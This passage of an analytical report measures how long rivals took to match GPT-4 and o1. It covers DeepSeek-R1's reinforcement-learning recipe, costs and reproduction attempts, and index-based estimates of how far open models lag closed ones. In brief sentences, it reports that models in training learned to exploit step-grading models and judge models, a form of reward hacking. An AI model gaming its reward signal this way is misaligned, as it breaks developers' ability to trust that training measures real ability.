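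| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.3 |

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, gives an interval of 16 months measured from the original GPT-4, or two months measured from GPT-4o, which it also equalled on the ECI. The right figure here is 16 months, because the original GPT-4 is the landmark. The gap to GPT-4o was so short because closed models had gained only three points on the ECI in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They gained 14 points in the next seven months, between GPT-4o and o1.

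The scores are uncertain. The June 2023 update scored four points lower than the original, though OpenAI presumably did not intend to make GPT-4 worse, and the range for the original is wide enough to include GPT-4o. If the June version is the target, another Meta model, Llama 3 70B, passed it earlier, on 18 April 2024, after ten months. Under the generous 5% rule that Epoch AI uses for its later measurements of open models, Llama 3 70B would probably also count as matching the original, after 13 months.

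Matching the raw ability of GPT-4's later versions seems to be only slightly harder than matching the original's. Cloutier and colleagues argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, not smarter, and the small gains on the ECI are consistent with that. A million tokens of input cost $30 with GPT-4 at launch and $5 with GPT-4o. A rival that equalled GPT-4's scores in 2024 at GPT-4's original price had matched the landmark but could not have sold much of its model's output. Matching the price as well required gains in efficiency, which ability benchmarks don't measure.

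Developers can exploit the ambiguity. Anthropic's launch table for Claude 3 Opus compared it with OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer GPT-4 Turbo had higher reported scores. The comparison was fair for establishing when a rival matched the original GPT-4, but a customer choosing between the two companies in March 2024 would have cared more about the GPT-4 Turbo scores.

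### Why it took a year

Compute is the most obvious explanation for the delay. In July 2023 Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, each company's best model at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, which it labels speculative, and that Llama 2 70B used about a twenty-sixth. Claude 2 scored 119.4 and Llama 2 70B scored 113.2. Mistral Large used half of GPT-4's compute and scored 120.9. The first open model to use more compute than GPT-4 was also the first open model to score above the original GPT-4.

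Other models released around the same time don't fit this pattern. Qwen2-72B came within half a point of GPT-4 with a seventh of its compute, a month before Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek V3 went well past GPT-4 with a sixth. Part of this may be due to developers targeting the benchmarks, but much of it is real progress in efficiency. Epoch AI observes that companies with little compute have learned to use it well, and gives DeepSeek as its example. By mid-2024, a rival no longer needed OpenAI's budget to match GPT-4. In 2023 nobody had yet shown how to do so without it, so followers first had to spend time assembling a similar number of chips.

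Some of the delay came from rivals starting late. Google merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023, said in May that Gemini was in training, and announced the model seven months later. Three former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral AI that spring, after GPT-4 came out, and about ten months later it had a model within five MMLU points of GPT-4. A rival that began serious work after GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 could hardly have finished much sooner than Google did, because it had to gather chips and data, train for months and test the result. OpenAI had a further advantage because it had finished training GPT-4 about seven months before release and spent that time testing it.

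Anthropic's delay seems to be due more to limited compute than to a late start. Its founders had worked on GPT-3, and it released the first Claude on the same day as GPT-4, but it still took almost a year to match GPT-4. It had been working on large models all along but lacked the money for a training run of GPT-4's size.

The release dates show little sign that OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 slowed its rivals. OpenAI published the design of GPT-3, and the first model that plausibly equalled it, HyperCLOVA, appeared twelve months later. It published almost nothing about GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus appeared after slightly less than twelve months. This one comparison cannot isolate the effect of secrecy, because far more money went into matching GPT-4 than GPT-3, and the extra effort may have offset a real handicap. Rivals in 2023 could also more quickly query the model through the API, hire people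 who knew how such models worked, and recognise its value, which by Cottier's account Google and DeepMind had missed with GPT-3.

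## Published scores and training recipes: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4, and again did not publish the model's design. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, and published a long account of how it trained the model. Outsiders can therefore see in some detail how a rival caught up with o1, which they could not do for GPT-4.

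### What a reasoning model does

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Ordinary models do this to some extent if the user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model goes much further because its developer has trained it with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests. Along the way, the model may try one method, find a mistake, and start again with another.

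DeepSeek compared R1 with GPT-4o on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. More computation alone does not close that gap. When DeepSeek ran GPT-4o 64 times on each question of another contest and took the most common answer, the model's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

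On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and a smaller model called o1-mini. The accompanying post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), also gave scores for the full o1, which the public could not yet use. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 15 questions and is for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the questions and o1 solved 74%. o1's score rose to 83% when it took a majority vote over 64 attempts per question, and to 93% when a program picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

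OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. It reported that o1's scores improved steadily with more of this training, and also improved when the model spent longer on each question. It published several complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning, but not the training algorithm, the training questions, the rule for rewarding answers, the model's size or the compute used.

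OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning from users, who saw only a summary. It wanted to leave the reasoning unedited to monitor for signs of manipulation, but it did not want to show customers unedited text. Another reason it listed was "competitive advantage". A rival that could collect o1's full reasoning could have trained a model on it.

### The first followers

Five models followed within about four months. The table counts days from 12 September 2024, when o1-preview scored 44.6% on the AIME.

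| Model | Developer | Released | Days | AIME 2024 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% | closed |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% | open |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | none at launch | closed |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% | closed |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% | open |

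On the AIME mathematics competition alone, DeepSeek matched o1-preview in ten weeks, and Alibaba matched it in eleven with an open model, QwQ-32B-Preview. But QwQ-32B-Preview scored only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where o1-preview scored 73.3%.

DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and described a similar approach, with rewards for correct final answers and no tree search. It seems more likely that the two companies developed their methods independently than that one copied the other, although both had seen OpenAI show that the approach worked.

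### R1-Zero: training on right and wrong answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its method, begins with an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text. The base model has 671 billion parameters but uses just 37 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Developers normally train a base model to imitate good answers next. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that imitating people would stop the model from finding better methods of its own.

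DeepSeek gave the model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and asked it to write its working in one marked section and its answer in another. Fixed rules set the reward. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 or 0. For programming, it ran the code against test cases. Answers in the right format earned a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them.

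These rules do not grade the intermediate steps. DeepSeek had tried training a separate model to grade each step, but it was hard to define a step and harder to tell whether one was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the grader's errors, which is much harder to do when the grader is a program that compares two numbers.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, turns the rewards into changes in the model. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer $i$ receives an "advantage" that depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the others:

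$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct answer scores 0.75 above the average. The standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The training questions therefore have to be ones that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

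Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D\Big)$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and $\rho_i$ is the probability that the adjusted model would write answer $i$, divided by the probability before the adjustment. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely. The clip function limits how much the model can gain from a large change on one batch of answers. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and the small constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for that. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps so that the model could keep changing.

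PPO, the standard algorithm before GRPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how good an unfinished answer is. AlphaGo's value network did the same job for Go positions. GRPO instead uses the group's average score, which saves a lot of memory. DeepSeek argues that unfinished reasoning is also hard to judge, because the model may later reject what it has written. On a small model, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well as GRPO, so GRPO's advantage is mostly that it uses less memory and is easier to tune.

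DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's tree search on language but gave it up, because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go and DeepSeek could not train a value model good enough to guide the search. OpenAI had not disclosed whether o1 used search, so DeepSeek had to test the method itself.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its reasoning grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. The word "wait", which the model writes when it goes back over a step, was almost absent at first and became common after about step 8,000. Some of the improvement came from the engineers doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which immediately raised both length and score.

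DeepSeek presents this as a model discovering how to reason, but the base model had already trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many answers that OpenAI's models had written and other people had posted online. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers on purpose. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of going further and training directly on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

### From R1-Zero to R1

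R1-Zero was good at mathematics and unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its working, was hard to read, and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages to fix this:

1. It collected a few thousand examples of readable working. R1-Zero wrote the originals, DeepSeek kept those with correct answers, and people rewrote some in a conversational style. A language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate the examples.
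2. It ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on reasoning questions, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping the working in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to answer a much larger set of questions, kept only the correct answers, and added examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. This gave about 800,000 examples for another round of imitation.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general questions. For general questions, where no program can check the answer, other models judged helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these judges only in the last 400 steps, because the model learned to exploit them if training went on for longer.

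The scores after each stage show what that stage contributed. The AIME tests mathematics, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
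| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

To get a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek trained it to imitate a few thousand readable examples. This made it much better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning then restored its ability in mathematics, but not all of its ability in science. R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond, and on the Chinese national mathematics olympiad by 88.1% to 78.8%.

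DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It did not apply reinforcement learning to these distilled models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. At this size, training on a strong model's reasoning therefore works better and takes less computing than repeating the process that produced it. The distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the AIME, above o1-preview, but only 49.1% on GPQA Diamond.

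### How R1 compared with o1

o1 also changed between announcement and release. OpenAI (2024) dated its system card for the full o1 to 5 December 2024, and the version in DeepSeek's comparison carries the date 17 December. DeepSeek had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so it took that version's scores from OpenAI's own reports.

| Test | o1-preview, September | o1, September | o1, December | R1, January |
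|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH, contest problems (%) | 85.5 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 92.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs (%) | none | none | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot, code editing (%) | none | none | 61.7 | 53.3 |
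| SimpleQA, factual questions (%) | none | none | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close to it in programming contests. Its lead of 0.6 percentage points on the AIME was equivalent to less than a tenth of one question on a 15-question paper. R1 was clearly behind o1 in factual knowledge and code editing, and it scored below even o1-preview on GPQA Diamond.

The o1 and R1 scores also come from different test set-ups. OpenAI tested the September models at the highest setting for computation per question, while DeepSeek limited R1 to 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek built its own Codeforces test from ten contests, so its ratings are only roughly comparable with OpenAI's.

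R1's training data might have included some of the older questions. DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared ten consecutive words or word pieces with a test question, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it was held after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%, so R1 was still close to o1 but no longer ahead.

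Blind votes supported the claim that R1 nearly matched o1. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model in the Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

### The peer-reviewed paper and the $294,000

DeepSeek published a revised account of R1 in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores and training settings for each stage, and a long supplement covers data, safety tests and cost. Developers of leading language models seldom submit them for peer review at a journal. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's reviewers, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide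 all the answers*) that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" so that others could check and improve the algorithms. He thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

The January paper had contained no cost or hardware figures, and DeepSeek supplied them during the review, as heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reports. They assume a rental price of $2 an hour for each of Nvidia's H800 GPUs:

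| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the examples for imitation | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total leaves out the base model, which cost DeepSeek about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reasoning stage was therefore about a twentieth of the combined cost. The table also omits trial runs on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, abandoned approaches, the six distilled models, salaries, and the cost of buying the chips. In his estimate of GPT-3's cost, Cottier assumed that a developer's total compute was two to five times that of its final run. DeepSeek has not disclosed the equivalent ratio for R1.

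DeepSeek used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, less than twelve days in total. GPT-4's rivals had to assemble chips and train for months before they knew whether they had matched it. A company that already had a base model as good as DeepSeek-V3 could try to match o1 in a few weeks, and try again if it failed.

### Forty-six days or eight and a half months

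The time DeepSeek needed to match o1 depends on which version of o1 starts the clock and on which test decides the match. All of these intervals have some justification:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's December version of o1, 17 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 34 |
| Full o1, 5 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 46 |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
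| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 258 |

The 46-day figure is the weakest evidence for a short lead. OpenAI published o1's 74.4% score on the AIME in September, so counting from December leaves out almost three months in which rivals knew what was possible and were working towards it. Counting from December does show how long the full o1 had no free alternative, but that period mostly reflects how long OpenAI took to release it.

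For mathematics and programming contests, the best estimate of the lag is 130 days, the time between the public releases of o1-preview and R1. R1 beat the o1 scores that OpenAI had announced when it released o1-preview. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also gives 130 days for R1, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. It counts from the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well as R1, which was the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. On that index, R1 was therefore about as good as the models OpenAI had released in September, or slightly worse, and had not necessarily matched the full o1.

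Cloutier and colleagues find the longest interval using a composite of harder tests. They chose these tests for the period after o1's release and ran most of them themselves. The tests include the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of obscure expert-level questions that they admit has many flaws. R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI on this composite in January. An updated version, R1-0528, scored 78 in May, closing the initial gap about eight and a half months after o1-preview.

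R1-0528 is the safest choice for someone who needs an open model that equals o1 on several kinds of task. It is weaker evidence of how fast DeepSeek worked, because by May a company with R1's recipe could also learn from newer closed models.

### Rebuilding R1

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models under a licence that lets anyone use them, along with code for running them. It did not release its training code. In January it also withheld the training questions, and the *Nature* paper came with only samples of the data. People could run R1 immediately, but to reproduce its training they had to supply the missing code and data themselves.

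Attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result began within days. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Jiayi Pan, used the R1-Zero method to train a model with 3 billion parameters on a simple number game, for about $30 in rented computing. The model learned to check and revise its attempts. This confirmed, though only on one narrow task, that the basic effect did not depend on something DeepSeek had left out of its published method.

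Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, announced Open-R1 on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release. The project planned to reproduce first the distilled models, then the pure reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, and finally R1's full sequence of training stages. It had a data set of 220,000 worked mathematics problems within two weeks and declared the first step complete in late May. That step used R1 to write the training examples, much as OpenFold had relied on AlphaFold 2's predictions, so it reproduced the distillation but not the process DeepSeek had used to train R1.

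Reinforcement learning from a base model took longer to reproduce. In March 2025, about eight weeks after DeepSeek published R1, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University scored 50% on the AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek had reported 47% for its own experiment at that size, using twice as many training steps. The researchers complained that the published accounts of o1 and R1 left out key details, and they had to change the algorithm to reach their score. None of these projects repeated the training of the full 671-billion-parameter model, which produced the scores that made R1 famous.

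Some of the published details are hard to reconcile. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through its data. That implies about 208,000 questions, but the reasoning questions DeepSeek lists total fewer than 90,000. The third stage of R1's recipe is also unclear. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training the base model on the 800,000 examples, but a survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), interprets this stage as continuing from the second-stage model. A group rebuilding R1 would have to try both starting points.

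Model size was another obstacle. DeepSeek found that its method gave no meaningful improvement on the AIME with two early models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It advises others to start with a large model. Few academic groups can run reinforcement learning on hundreds of billions of parameters, even if the computing for a single successful run would cost only $294,000.

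Companies had more reason to improve on R1 than to reproduce it exactly. In early March 2025, about six weeks after R1's release, Alibaba published the finished version of QwQ-32B, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as R1. Alibaba reported an AIME score of 79.5%, almost the same as R1's.

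## Index measurements: how many months open models trail closed ones

R1's lag behind o1 may have been unusually short or long. To find a typical lag, researchers place many models on one scale and compare the best open-weight model with the closed ones over time. Estimates published since October 2025 range from about two months to about six, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers calculate the lag.

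### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Because developers move on from a benchmark once most models score near the top, a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 have usually taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, links them through the models in between, which took some of the older tests and some of the newer ones. Its method estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using an S-shaped curve:

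$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A model eight points more capable would score 69% if the benchmark's slope were 0.1 and 92% if it were 0.3. The same gap on the index can therefore produce a much larger score difference on one benchmark than on another.

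The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When it launched the index, Epoch reported that five more points went with about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If five points still correspond to a doubling, a model eight points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long.

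The scale also shifts slightly, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model when it adds new results. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at seven points and compared it to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which was then about six. In its May 2026 scores, o3 and GPT-5 are less than three points apart. Point gaps from different editions are therefore not exactly comparable.

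### Gaps in months and gaps in points

*How far behind is open-source AI?* defines the lag of an open model with score $S$ as

$$G = D - T$$

where $D$ is the model's release date and $T$ is the first date on which any closed model scored $S$ or more. Take Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka gives it 337 points on the index he uses. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September.

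This gap is backward-looking because it is measured from an open model back to an earlier closed model that equals it. The intervals in the earlier sections run forward from a landmark such as GPT-4 until somebody matches it, so they cannot be calculated before the match happens. On 3 December 2026, for example, no open model had matched the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which had 368 points on the same index. The backward-looking gap can be calculated on any day, but it measures the age of the ability that open models already have and does not predict how long they will need to reach 368.

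The gap in months does not show how far open models are behind the best closed model. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the best open model in June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 had 51 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about a week before, had 60. The release of a much better closed model immediately widens the gap in points, but it doesn't change the gap in months, which is measured from the release of GPT-5.4.

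### Epoch AI's two averages

Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published the first of its two estimates on 30 October 2025, and he and Jack Edwards published the second on 29 May 2026.

| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 |
| Average lag | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 4 months |
| Average gap in ECI points | 7 (90% interval 0 to 14) | 8 (90% interval 7 to 11) |
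| Averaged over | levels of the index | days |

The October estimate is "3 months" in its headline, but four months is well inside its uncertainty interval, so the two studies do not show that the lag grew.

Epoch AI also averaged the gap differently in its October and May estimates. For October, it plotted the best open score and the best closed score over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each level of the index. For May, it calculated how far behind the best open model was on each day. The difference matters most for 2023 and early 2024, because closed models gained only three points on the ECI in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An average over index levels gives that period the weight of only three points, although it covers 14 of the study's 34 months. The October figure therefore probably understates how far behind open models were on a typical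 day in those years.

The gap has varied widely around either average. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. There was no measurable gap for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September.

Missing scores are another source of error, since Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it rates a model. In October 2025 the best open model with a rating was DeepSeek's R1-0528, ten points behind GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the real gap was probably smaller, and expected two unrated models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, to beat R1-0528. The gap did prove smaller once Epoch AI rated a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which by May 2026 had a score of 145.8, only four points below GPT-5. However, gpt-oss-120b apparently did not beat R1-0528, scoring 140.8 to its 142.2.

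The May 2026 study has a similar omission, with no ECI for V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released on 24 April. On the Artificial Analysis index, V4 Pro came closer to the closed frontier than any open model before it, 2.2 months behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. A four-month lag may therefore be slightly too long for that spring. Epoch AI says it may also be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

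### Why eight points is not simply four months

The best closed score rose from 128.8 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 15.7 points a year. At that speed an eight-point gap would take

$$\frac{8}{15.7} \times 12 \approx 6.1 \text{ months}$$

to cross, yet Epoch AI reports four.

Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule described earlier, under which a closed model can be a few points ahead and still count as matched. Epoch AI applies this rule when it measures the lag in months, but not when it subtracts scores to get the gap in points. Kimi K2.6, the best open model with a score in the May data, has 151.6 points, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months, almost exactly the result of the division. Four months is how long closed models have been clearly ahead,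 which is a reasonable measure, but the eight-point difference corresponds to a somewhat wider gap.

The division also assumes that the frontier rises steadily, which was roughly true in early 2026 but not before. Closed models gained 14 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. At that pace, gaining eight points would take four months, but at the pace of the preceding 14 months it would take about three years. This is partly why the October 2025 figures are so inconsistent. The frontier rose about ten points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so seven points should have meant a lag of about eight months, more than twice the 3.5 months that Epoch AI measured.

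### Days behind at release

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, made a similar calculation on 3 December 2026. He used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index rather than its Intelligence Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate. This type of method, which the ECI also uses, estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together.

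| Open model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

These five are examples of major releases, not an average. The first four lags rise from 71 days to 130, then fall to 95 and 64, so they show no clear trend over more than two years. Ergo was the best American open model but not the best overall, and Raschka puts the leading American and Chinese open models about three months apart.

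Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by 3 December, 29 days later. Its score still matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which was by then 29 days older. The lag grows by one day each day, even if closed developers release nothing, and falls only when a better open model comes out. Kimi K3, which started at 95 days behind in July, would have been at least 190 days behind by 3 November if nobody had released a better open model in the meantime.

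On a chart this makes a sawtooth. If each leading open model is $L$ days behind at release and the next one arrives after $R$ days, the average over all days is

$$L + \frac{R}{2}$$

With a lag of 64 days at release and 100 days between releases, the average lag is 114 days, because the lag grows each day until the next release. Measuring on release day therefore gives open models their smallest lag. Epoch AI's daily average for 2026 is closer to the lag a user faces on an ordinary day.

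The lag also depends on which release date is used. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. The lag would be 52 days if measured by the presentation date. Raschka uses the date of the weights, which is right for judging when an open model matched a closed one, since nobody could download the model before then. He also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so all the figures are lags between public releases.

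### Changing indexes and Mozilla's report

News reports mostly quote the Intelligence Index, which is useful for comparing models in the same month but not for following a gap over time. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the two best open models at 54 points and GPT-5.5 at 60. Seven weeks later the best open model scored only 51, although it was better than every open model before it. The score was lower because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with different tests.

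Artificial Analysis changed its tests again in the autumn. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equal categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the rebuild was meant to stop laboratories from training on most of the test. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

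The gap had apparently tripled since April, from 6 points to 18. Some of the increase is real, because Claude Fable 5.2 was a large step up, but some is due to the new tests, on which Chinese models did slightly worse. These numbers are not enough to separate the two effects. On the Progress Index, which rates every model on one scale, the best open model was about three months behind on 3 December, well within the range of the previous two years. Tom's Hardware also mentions a forecast that the lag could reach nine months if Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

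Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has published two editions of a report on open models. In July 2026 it announced that the performance gap had "narrowed to just 3%". A percentage like this doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as the ECI, it is meaningless, because adding 100 to every score would shrink the percentage.

The second edition of Mozilla's report, dated 15 September, found a gap of about 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Time horizons can be converted into a lag in months because they grow by doubling. If closed models' horizons doubled every four months, for example, an open model with half the horizon would be four months behind. The result is close to Epoch AI's four months and is a partly independent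 check, because it uses the length of tasks rather than an average of benchmark scores. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. The same edition put the best open model three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, using data up to 1 September, before the index was rebuilt.

### How 71 days and 16 months can both be right

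Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out, counting from the release of GPT-4o. It matched the original GPT-4 about 16 months after that model's release. Closed models had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

That flat stretch also made the backward-looking gap drop suddenly. On 7 June 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, with an ECI of 125.4. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-4, so Qwen2-72B was almost 15 months behind. Llama 3.1 405B came out six and a half weeks later with an ECI of 129.0 and was about two months behind. Because the closed frontier had been nearly flat for over a year at that level, a gain of only 3.6 points was enough to match a much more recent closed model.

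The exact figures still depend on the index and the rule for counting a match. By ECI point scores, the first closed model to equal Llama 3.1 405B was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days earlier. Under Epoch AI's tolerance for small score differences, the two models were level, so there was no lag. The same tolerance shortens the time it took an open model to match GPT-4 to about 14 months, because Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as a match for GPT-4, with 126.

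Downloadable models took 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4's abilities, which is the figure a government would want if it were asking how long those abilities stayed out of public hands. A company choosing a model in late July 2024 would have cared more about the 71-day gap, and would have needed a new figure by mid-September, when o1-mini was out.

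## Private tests and government evaluations of the gap

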